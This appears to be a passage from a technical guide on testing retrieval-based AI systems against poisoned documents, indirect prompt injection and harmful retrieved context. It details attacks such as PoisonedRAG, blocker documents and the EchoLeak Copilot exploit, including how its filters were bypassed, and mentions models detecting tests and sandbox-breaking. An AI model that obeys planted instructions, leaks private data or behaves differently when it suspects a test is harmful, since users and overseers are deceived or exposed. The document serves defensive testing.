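The best-known result is the 97% attack success rate that Zou and colleagues reported on Natural Questions. Without access to the retriever, they planted five false texts for each of 100 questions in a corpus of 2,681,468 passages. Google's PaLM 2 then answered each question using the top five retrieved passages. Planted texts filled 96% of those places, so the result corresponds to the last column of the table. It mostly shows what a model does when almost everything it reads is false, and it isn't evidence that a model usually follows false text over true text when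 it reads both.

The size of the corpus made little difference, since a planted text only has to outscore the few best true passages. In a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, the rate for the same questions was 95%. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article.

The team tested eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. The attack succeeded on Natural Questions 88% to 97% of the time, compared with 62% for planted texts that told the model what to answer. Two kinds of machine-generated gibberish did far worse. One was almost always retrieved but had a success rate of only 1%. The other was designed to produce the chosen answer but was never retrieved, and its success rate was 2%.

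The automatic scoring somewhat overstated the attack's success because it counted any response that contained the false answer. For example, it counted GPT-4's reply that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in this one. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Reading a sample of the answers would help anyone repeating the test find such scoring errors.

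The attack is also hard to detect by measuring a system's general accuracy. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they hadn't targeted. Planted texts appeared in the search results for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers.

### When the attacker has only one document

An attacker would find it hard to get five texts into the top five results on a site with moderators. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed only one text per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions dropped to between 52% and 69% with four GPT models.

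Some attacks in the original experiments failed because the planted text included the correct answer. For example, a text meant to make GPT-3.5 answer that an ion is called sulfate mentioned that it is typically known as acetate, and the model answered "acetate". Later attacks include the correct answer on purpose, along with a reason to disregard it.

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, uses a single text that presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by the latest data. It succeeded 85–97% of the time on the Natural Questions dataset. In one version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it can also affect answers to related questions. Success rates stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five.

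*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that uses a single document to target questions that combine several facts. The document covers each person, place and relationship in the question, cites a suitable institution as support and gives a recent date. Averaged over six models, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. The rates were lower, 54–61% with GPT-3.5, when three rounds of related conversation came before the question. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier conversation may have supplied evidence for the correct answer.

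In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested these attacks under the same conditions, along with a new one. In the new attack, the attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it treats as reliable and where it expresses uncertainty. The attacker then plants a document that describes the standard answer as historically correct but reports an official revision. In one example, the document stated that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* had been listed as having 23 episodes, then cited a dated production record that put the total at 24, and the model answered 24.

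The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with one planted text and five retrieved passages.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 34% | 33% | 14% |
| Direct instruction to the model | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 65% | 49% | 60% |
| AuthChain | 58% | 63% | 33% |
| Official revision (Zhao and colleagues) | 82% | 82% | 40% |

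Most of the older attacks did worse here than in the papers that introduced them. AuthChain, for instance, originally reached 79% on MS MARCO with a similar Llama model. Some of the difference probably comes from scoring, since Zhao and colleagues used a judge model that counted a response as a success only if it endorsed the false answer. They were also comparing these attacks with their own, which gave them less reason to make the others perform as well as possible.

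No attack works best on every dataset and model. CorruptRAG did better than the newer attack on MS MARCO. The attack in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a document that names the correct answer and denies it. With Mistral 7B, it beat the other attacks tested on all three datasets, but different attacks did better with some other models. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle another.

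### A document against built-in knowledge

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that in 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to ignore the change and answer from memory. In 2024, Xie and colleagues traced this result to the crude swaps, finding that models readily accepted a contradicting passage when it was coherent and convincing.

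Recent commercial models also mostly follow the context when it conflicts with their built-in knowledge. In one test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so 98.2% of the time, but 84.0% when the conflict was set up over several turns of conversation. Claude's rate fell from 94.2% to 85.1%, while Gemini's hardly changed, from 97.1% to 96.0%. But Gemini followed the context only 11.8% of the time when the prompt told it to rely on what it already knew, so developers can change this default, although changing it everywhere would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

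A document also has more influence when the model already gives some support to the document's answer, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). A false document is therefore especially likely to mislead a model when it repeats a mistake the model tends to make anyway. The same paper reports that a model can check a claim, explicitly reject it, and still base its final answer on it. Tests should score the final answer, because sceptical remarks before it are weak evidence that the model resisted the claim.

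Warnings don't reliably help either. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave two small open models medical evidence that contradicted common sense, with notes from a stronger model flagging the problem. The models noticed the implausibility more often and became slightly less certain, but still tended to accept the evidence. Larger models can also be misled. In one case in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence made GPT-5 more confident in a piece of misinformation and changed its later advice.

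### One document against another

When retrieved passages disagree, the number on each side affects the answer, as PoisonedRAG's rise from 48% to 100% shows. The order of the passages also matters. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on six kinds of disagreement, including outdated facts and misinformation, and found that the models consistently favoured whatever came earlier in the context. A planted text that copies the question will often rank first, and many systems put passages in rank order, so copying the question may help the text both to be retrieved and to be favoured by the model.

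The wording of false passages can mislead a model even when most of the passages it retrieves are correct. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, altered genuine passages to give wrong answers, and mixed these with correct passages. When three-quarters of the passages were correct, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 2.5% of the time. That rose to 46.1% when the researchers added an institution's endorsement and a recent date to the false passages, even though correct passages were still in the majority.

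Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they added more correct passages to the context. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct passages seems to weaken a false text much less when that text explains why the other passages are wrong.

Other research has looked for features that make a text convincing to a model. Wan and colleagues found that relevance to the question mattered most, and Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics and quotations made AI search systems rank a source higher (both cited in *MillStone*, 2025). *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how models and people responded to arguments in an online forum. The number of paragraphs, the variety of vocabulary and the words a reply shared with the original post helped predict whether it persuaded a model, but not whether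 it persuaded a person. Employees who review documents may therefore misjudge which ones will sway the system.

Most of these features are also signs of good writing. In another experiment by Chang and colleagues, half the passages were false. When the team rewrote the true ones to set out each step of the evidence, the models' average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%. Likewise, *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that attacks written as corrections look just like legitimate updates. A test set should therefore include some genuine corrections. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by rejecting every document that contradicts an older one.

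### How far the laboratory results carry over

PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker can put text into the corpus. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with forum posts largely supports this assumption for agents that search the web. The assumption is still open to question for private collections, and Chang and colleagues say they have not tested their attack on collections with strict access controls or checks on content.

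Many experiments also insert the planted text as a ready-made passage, although a real system would first process the document it came from. *Confundo* (2026) found that existing attacks worked only when the documents were short enough to skip this step. The paper introduces a new attack designed to survive processing, and warns that a company that tests itself with older attacks may see weak results and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

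A real attacker also has to guess how people will phrase their questions, but this turns out to be a small obstacle. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the texts, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. AuthChain, which doesn't copy the question into its texts, lost at most four percentage points on that dataset.

Another objection is that the questions had short factual answers, such as a name or a number, whereas people often want advice or a long report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) partly addresses this by testing reports from two open-source research agents, each with three models, and from Google's Gemini Deep Research. None of the reports endorsed the researchers' prepared false conclusions when no document was planted, but an average of 54.7% did when one was. The document's apparent authority and style affected the results,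 while its rank in the search results and the addition of further false documents had little effect. The finding on rank doesn't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues', because an agent gathers material over many searches and the first result may not end up first in its context.

PoisonedRAG's main experiments involved a single search, whereas an agent could notice a suspicious claim and search for confirmation. Zou and colleagues also tested an early kind of agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded less often against it, at 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in which true records were available alongside a false document that offered a ready-made answer. The agents often found the true records but accepted the false document anyway. Telling them to verify their answers reduced the problem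 but didn't eliminate it.

Repeated searching can spread an error. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted five documents designed to influence an agent's follow-up questions. Contamination reached 26.4% across 25 questions, on a scale that weights the affected claims in a report by type. As the agent built on its earlier findings, the false material moved from the report's general framing into statements treated as established facts, which readers are less likely to question.

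The hardest objection to settle is that the original models are old. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reused PoisonedRAG's published texts, with five planted and ten passages retrieved. Llama 2 13B, one of the original models, gave the false answer 77–87% of the time, depending on the dataset, while GPT-4o gave it 23–40% of the time. So the older texts do work less well on a better model, although GPT-4o is no longer new either.

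*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes newer models. Its attack, which uses two documents that work together, succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank the first two models. The study also focused more on getting malicious output than on changing facts, and Claude's response was unsafe in only one scenario. Together with the results on GPT-5.5 and deep-research agents, this suggests that newer models are harder to fool with crude texts but still often accept a well-written false document. Measuring how often would require repeating the best single-document attacks on the latest models.

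### Documents that stop the system from answering

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. For example, a manufacturer might prefer a chatbot to say nothing about a product recall, which doesn't require inventing a false story. In the optimisation problem, R_i becomes a refusal or a statement that the information isn't available. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, called this attack jamming and the planted texts blocker documents. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* counts it among the attacks that can work with a single document.

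A blocker has to meet the same two conditions. The retriever must pick it, and its content must give the model a reason not to answer. It might claim that the records on the subject are unreliable, or make a harmless question look dangerous so that the model's safety training leads it to refuse. Many systems make this easier by instructing the model to say when the documents don't contain the answer, as Zou and colleagues' prompt did. The instruction is sensible because it reduces made-up answers, but it also explicitly allows the model not to answer.

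Users can check a false date against another source, but they will probably mistake "I couldn't find any information on that" for an ordinary gap in the collection. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes SafeRAG, a set of security tests that includes denial-of-service documents, which cause this kind of reply. In these tests, common RAG components were vulnerable even to obvious attacks.

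Attack success rates can understate the damage that planted texts do. Zhao and colleagues, for example, count a refusal as a failed attack. That is reasonable when the aim is a particular false answer, but a planted text that turns a correct answer into "I don't know" has still done damage. In one of Jiao and colleagues' experiments, removing suspicious passages from the five retrieved cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 8%, but only 60% of the responses contained the correct answer. At least 32% contained neither the attacker's answer nor the right one.

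### Running the test

A team can run these tests on a copy of its index, so that no false document reaches a real user. It first records the system's normal answers to about 100 questions that matter to its users. It then adds one false document per question and asks each question again, in the original wording and in a few others. The documents should vary in style, from a bare false statement to a correction that carries a date and cites an institution, and some should be written to stop the system from answering. They should also go through the system's usual processing, so that the test includes any splitting of documents into passages.

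*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how Dong and colleagues test live search in a benchmark called SafeSearch. As in the forum-post experiment, the software alters only the search results. It adds one unreliable page, written by a language model, so every agent in the comparison sees the same evidence. The benchmark has 300 such cases.

For each question, the team records whether the planted text reached the model and whether the response was correct, the planted falsehood, some other error or no answer. If the text rarely reaches the model, the retriever is protecting the system, and a better-worded document could get past it. If the text reaches the model but the answer stays correct, the protection comes from the model or the other passages. Small differences between two versions of a system could easily be due to chance, because with 100 questions, a measured rate of 50%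 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction.

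## Testing whether the model obeys instructions placed in documents

A document that contains instructions can affect matters it never mentions, while a false document about the moon landing can mislead a system about little besides the moon landing. Suppose a customer adds a line to a support ticket telling any AI system that reads it to approve refunds without checking. The line makes no claim about the company's policy, so no other document contradicts it and a fact-checker would find nothing false. The attack works if the model treats the line as an order instead of as something a customer wrote.

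Greshake and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection and gave the first full account of it in 2023. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The team pointed out that once an application retrieves text, an outsider can reach the model by writing in a source the application uses. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program, because nothing in the context reliably separates commands from data. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, connects prompt injection to six of the ten risks on its list for AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

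Planted instructions can make an assistant forward somebody's email, which false statements can't do, but an attacker who only wants to change one answer has no clear reason to prefer instructions. Instructions to give a particular answer did worse than PoisonedRAG's false statements in Zou and colleagues' tests, and better in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### From planted text to effect

The attack works only if someone places the text, the system retrieves it, the model obeys it, and the result reaches the user or the outside world.

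The most obvious places for an attacker to plant instructions are public web pages and social media posts. Greshake and colleagues also list emails, which arrive without any search, and code packages that programmers download. The instructions can be invisible to readers. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, ran in a sidebar of the Edge browser and could read the page a user had open. The researchers found that it followed instructions they had hidden in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers don't display. Attackers could also hide instructions in images, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the system extracts text, so the same page may be dangerous to only some products.

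The retriever ranks a passage containing instructions like any other passage. The instructions need not relate to the user's question, so an attacker can attach them to text on whatever subject people ask about most. If the user asks for a summary of a particular page or email, its text goes into the context without being ranked.

When tested, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed similar prompts when they came from a web page, and kept following them for the rest of the conversation. The attacker didn't have to script the chatbot's replies. In one test, the planted text gave it the goal of learning the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their work. When the user said they were a journalist,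 it asked whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered a link to a supposed secret community. The link's address contained the user's name, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker.

Other tests produced wrong summaries and answers slanted towards a political viewpoint. In a mock email assistant built on GPT-4, the planted message made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, which could have spread the attack to their assistants. These tests showed that such attacks were possible with the models of early 2023, but the paper doesn't measure how often they worked. Instructions hidden in a code package could influence a programming assistant's suggestions, but much less so inside a larger program.

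### How permissions change the damage

What an obeyed instruction can do depends mainly on what the developer has connected to the model.

| What the system can do | What an obeyed instruction could cause |
|---|---|
| Show plain text | A slanted or false answer, or a missing source |
| Show links | A scam page behind innocent-looking link text |
| Read private files and load outside images | Private data sent out with no click |
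| Save memories | Influence over later conversations |
| Send messages | Private data sent to a stranger, or the same instruction passed on to colleagues |
| Run commands or make payments | Deleted files, installed software, lost money |

A widely used way to spot the worst cases is to check for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. If a system has all three, one planted instruction can be enough to steal the data. Meta has turned this into a rule that an agent needs human approval before combining them. A company chatbot that answers from the staff handbook and customers' tickets may have no way to send data outside. Adding web search could give it one, since a search query or a request for a page can carry data out.

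The trifecta is about theft, so a system that lacks one part can still do other damage, such as an agent with no private data deleting files. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, calls the trifecta a helpful heuristic but warns that attacks have worked with only two of the three properties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

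Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes, and any assistant that summarises it may follow the instructions it contains.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's material, including their email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that outsiders who couldn't use Copilot themselves could steal data by sending an employee an email. They reported the flaw to Microsoft and called it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the Aim team found it, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral,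 2025) analyses which defences failed.

The attack began with a plain email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier to catch emails with instructions for Copilot, but the team got past it by wording their email as if it were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. A short email has one embedding, so it comes up only when an employee asks about something close to its subject, and the attacker doesn't know what people will ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long email, expecting Copilot to split it into passages. Each section looked like a guide to a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and contained the same instructions. A question about office matters was then much more likely to bring up one of these sections.

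The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and include it in the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser would automatically request the image, sending the information to the attacker's server. Two more safeguards should have stopped this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The email also told its reader not to mention it, so Copilot didn't cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

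People call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something that brought the email up. The attack could leak only what was in Copilot's context at that moment. Ravia lists the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's material, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. A question about a planned merger could therefore have exposed far more than one about parental leave.

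Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on June 11. Customers did not have to install anything, and Ravia believes that no setting available to them would have prevented the attack. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public register, lists severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* says Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

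Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded images from outside content, along with the type of link it had previously missed, and that the patches reportedly added ways to exclude outside communications from some answers. These changes make it harder for injected instructions to reach the model and for data to leak out, but they would not help the model distinguish the contents of an email from an instruction it should follow.

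Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a name for the central fault. The Aim team calls it an LLM scope violation, meaning that text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The term is useful for testing because it identifies a warning sign other than suspicious wording. An outsider's email should not refer to the rest of the context, even in polite language.

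Microsoft has since fixed at least one other Copilot flaw that could disclose information, *CVE-2026-42824*. Its short public description classifies it as command injection, which doesn't establish whether a retrieved document was involved.

### Instructions already on the web

EchoLeak came from researchers looking for flaws. To find out what other people were doing, Google searched the public web for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages, mostly from the English-speaking web. Software first searched for known phrases from past attacks. Most of the matches were papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed what was left.

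Much of what remained was fairly harmless. One site used invisible text to ask AI assistants to change their tone. Some authors wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context. Others tried to get assistants to promote their business over competitors, in a few cases with elaborate text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Some sites told AI systems to leave, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

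Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. Several other pages contained commands meant to delete the files on an AI assistant user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw no sign that attackers were making significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

In Google's scan, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. The scan did not test whether any AI system had obeyed the text.

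The scan also had large blind spots. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and other sites that require a login or forbid crawling, and it contains no private email or company documents. Because the scan searched for familiar phrases, it would probably have missed an instruction worded as an ordinary request to a colleague, like the EchoLeak email, even on a public page. These limits may partly explain the low sophistication Google found.

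In a separate study around the same time, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several unrelated domains, which it took as evidence of organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents.

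Another security company, Check Point, looked at prompts instead of web pages. Its detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). That is much faster than the growth Google measured, but the two figures aren't comparable, because Check Point counted what its detectors flagged, and that count can also rise when the detectors improve or customers start using more agents.

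### Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

Businesses have also tried to give assistants lasting preferences. Many assistants have a memory feature that saves facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported finding over 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to put promotional instructions in this memory. A typical prompt instructed the assistant to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies came from 14 industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

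These instructions were in links, often behind a button offering to summarise the page with AI, rather than in retrieved documents. Clicking the link opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the assistant received it as the user's own request. Telling the model to distrust documents would not have helped.

Retrieval comes in after a memory is saved, when the system fetches the text and places it in the context. By then, the text looks like the user's preference. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated something similar in 2023 with a mock assistant that could take notes. A planted instruction made the assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read them. Microsoft lists emails, web pages and documents as other ways for such text to get into memory.

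Microsoft also points out that many of the sites had comment sections or forums. An assistant that has stored such a site as authoritative may give more weight to whatever strangers have posted there.

Microsoft's researchers found the prompts by checking links in 60 days of email traffic, so they measured attempts rather than successes. The results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft writes that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour in Copilot. The count of 31 companies is probably low, because it covers only email and free software can add such a button to any website.

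### How often current models obey

The most detailed recent figures come from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that organises public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It developed the benchmark with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the competition entries and chose 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. The benchmark has 37 scenarios, and an attack succeeds if it causes an irreversible harm such as leaked data, deleted files or an unwanted payment. Anthropic published the figures in September 2026.

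| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from developers other than Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%. Most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran without safeguards designed specifically for prompt injection, while the others may have had some. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, blocked requests went to an older Claude model, but excluding those runs left the attack success rate about the same.

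The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5, with p at 0.4%, the formula predicts a 5.8% success rate after 15 attempts, a little more than the measured 4.8%. The formula can be much further off. In February 2026, Anthropic tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks where it operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. From that, the formula would predict about 79% after eight attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and almost no attacks worked in others. With extra safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts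 against the same model worked.

Fable 5.1 also did worst at operating a computer, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. A system that reads documents and calls a few tools probably fits best under other tool use. But the benchmark doesn't count slanted answers, and a model that refuses to send files to a stranger might still follow a document's request to mention one brand first.

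Results also change with the choice of attacks. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The rate was 4.8% in the September results, which included 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios and also counted answers from the older fallback model. Anthropic leaves out models that took part in recent competitions, because attackers had tailored their entries to those models. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in the table was therefore tested on attacks designed for other models. An attacker who adapts to a specific model could succeed more often.

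Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, so these figures describe the previous model. Fable 5.2 is also more likely than other recent Claude models to identify its situation as a possible test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that resists an instruction because the scenario looks artificial may not resist it in a real inbox.

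### Testing a particular system

Published rates can help a team choose a model, but they don't cover the team's own retriever, tools and permissions. The team can test these on a copy of the system that has invented private data and tools that record a call without carrying it out. The planted instructions can be harmless, such as a request to end the answer with an unusual word or to send a message to an address the team owns. The test should include at least one planted instruction for each permission in the earlier table.

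The overall success rate combines three of the stages:

P(effect) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(carried out | obeyed)

Each needs a separate count. If none of 100 instructions hidden in web pages has any effect, the model may have ignored them, or the text-extraction software may have removed them before they reached the model. In the second case, the test hasn't measured whether the model obeys instructions, and the same instructions could succeed in a visible paragraph or an email. Besides checking the answers, the team needs records of tool calls, outgoing requests and saved memories, because damage can occur outside the answer's text. In EchoLeak, it happened in a request for an image.

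If no attack succeeds in n independent tests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could be up to about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose at random, so the real risk could be higher.

Running thousands of tests helps less if they are all versions of the same trick. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may have this problem, and reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. Testers should therefore vary the wording and placement of the instructions, and make some of them look like normal business requests to a human reader.

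The test set also needs harmless documents that contain instructions, such as recipes, manuals and office procedures. If a memo asks staff to send a form to the personnel department by Friday, the assistant should be able to report that without sending the form or refusing to read the memo. A few articles about prompt injection are also worth including, since these produced most of the false alarms in Google's scan.

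### Whether the problem can be solved

Developers and security specialists broadly agree that nobody has a complete solution to prompt injection. In a January 2025 post quoted by Willison, Google's security team wrote that it didn't expect any single defence to solve the problem entirely. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Fogel calls it an unsolved architectural problem, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point when he compared it with SQL injection.

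Commentators disagree about how much prompt injection matters if attack success rates keep falling. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers. By contrast, Willison considers a filter that stops 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because an attacker will search for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal the data.

Willison's argument is strongest for a system that holds valuable secrets and reads email from anyone, since attackers can keep trying with almost no effort. It is weaker when a failed attempt is likely to expose the attacker, or when success would only slant a summary. In those cases, cutting the success rate from one in four attempts to one in a thousand prevents a lot of harm. But a low success rate for known attacks is weaker protection than programmers have against SQL injection, which also works against commands nobody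 has thought of yet.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel wants companies to put more effort into limiting what a hijacked agent can do and stopping it quickly. Such limits can work even when the model obeys an attacker's instruction. For example, if the model follows an instruction to include an outside image meant to carry data out, the attacker gets nothing through that image if the chatbot can't load it.

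## Testing whether documents make the model answer harmful requests

A document can weaken a model's safeguards without containing a false statement or an instruction. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025; not the benchmark of the same name) describes a user who asks how to track somebody's location without consent. A model on its own refuses, but a search agent may look up court cases and turn them into an informative and unsafe summary. Nobody has tampered with the court cases, and only the user has bad intentions. A team that tests the model without documents will miss this harmful context effect.

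### Safe models with safe documents

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label the answers safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers with documents. Llama-3-8B had weaknesses in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

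The team also checked the documents with two classifiers, and counted a set of five documents as unsafe if both classifiers flagged at least one document in it. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models. The last column is a weighted average of the two before it.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
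| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Unsafe documents were much more dangerous than safe ones, but they were rare. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, so for Llama-3-8B the average is

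0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

If a perfect filter replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, and the affected questions then had the same rate as the others, the overall rate would fall only to 7.9%. If the system instead refused to answer those questions, the overall rate would be 7.5%. Either way, most of the increase from 0.3% would remain.

Zhan and colleagues tried a real filter on a search agent and got a similar result. On 313 harmful requests, the agent gave harmful answers 36.3% of the time. Removing the documents that a classifier flagged as unsafe lowered this to 35.2%.

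An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and noticed two patterns. In one, the model used a document's information for a new purpose, such as drawing on an article about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise someone on evading pursuit. In the other, the model added harmful details from its built-in knowledge, although it had been told to use only the documents. Rates of unsafe answers were nearly the same when the instructions allowed built-in knowledge.

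Gemma's low figures are misleading because they partly reflect how poorly it used documents. When the team gave the models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved documents, Gemma refused 22.2%, often because it failed to find the relevant information. Zephyr's figures hardly changed because its developers had already removed most of its safety training.

### Separating the answer from the topic

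Wikipedia paragraphs that two classifiers consider safe may still contain part of a harmful answer. To control for this, Indira Saravanan and Fraser bypassed the retriever and chose the documents themselves. Each of their 346 harmful questions has an answer in some Wikipedia article, and each model received every question in four conditions:

- no documents;
- the article with the answer;
- up to three articles on the same topic that do not answer the question;
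- up to three random articles on harmless subjects.

The researchers then measured how often each response gave the specific harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
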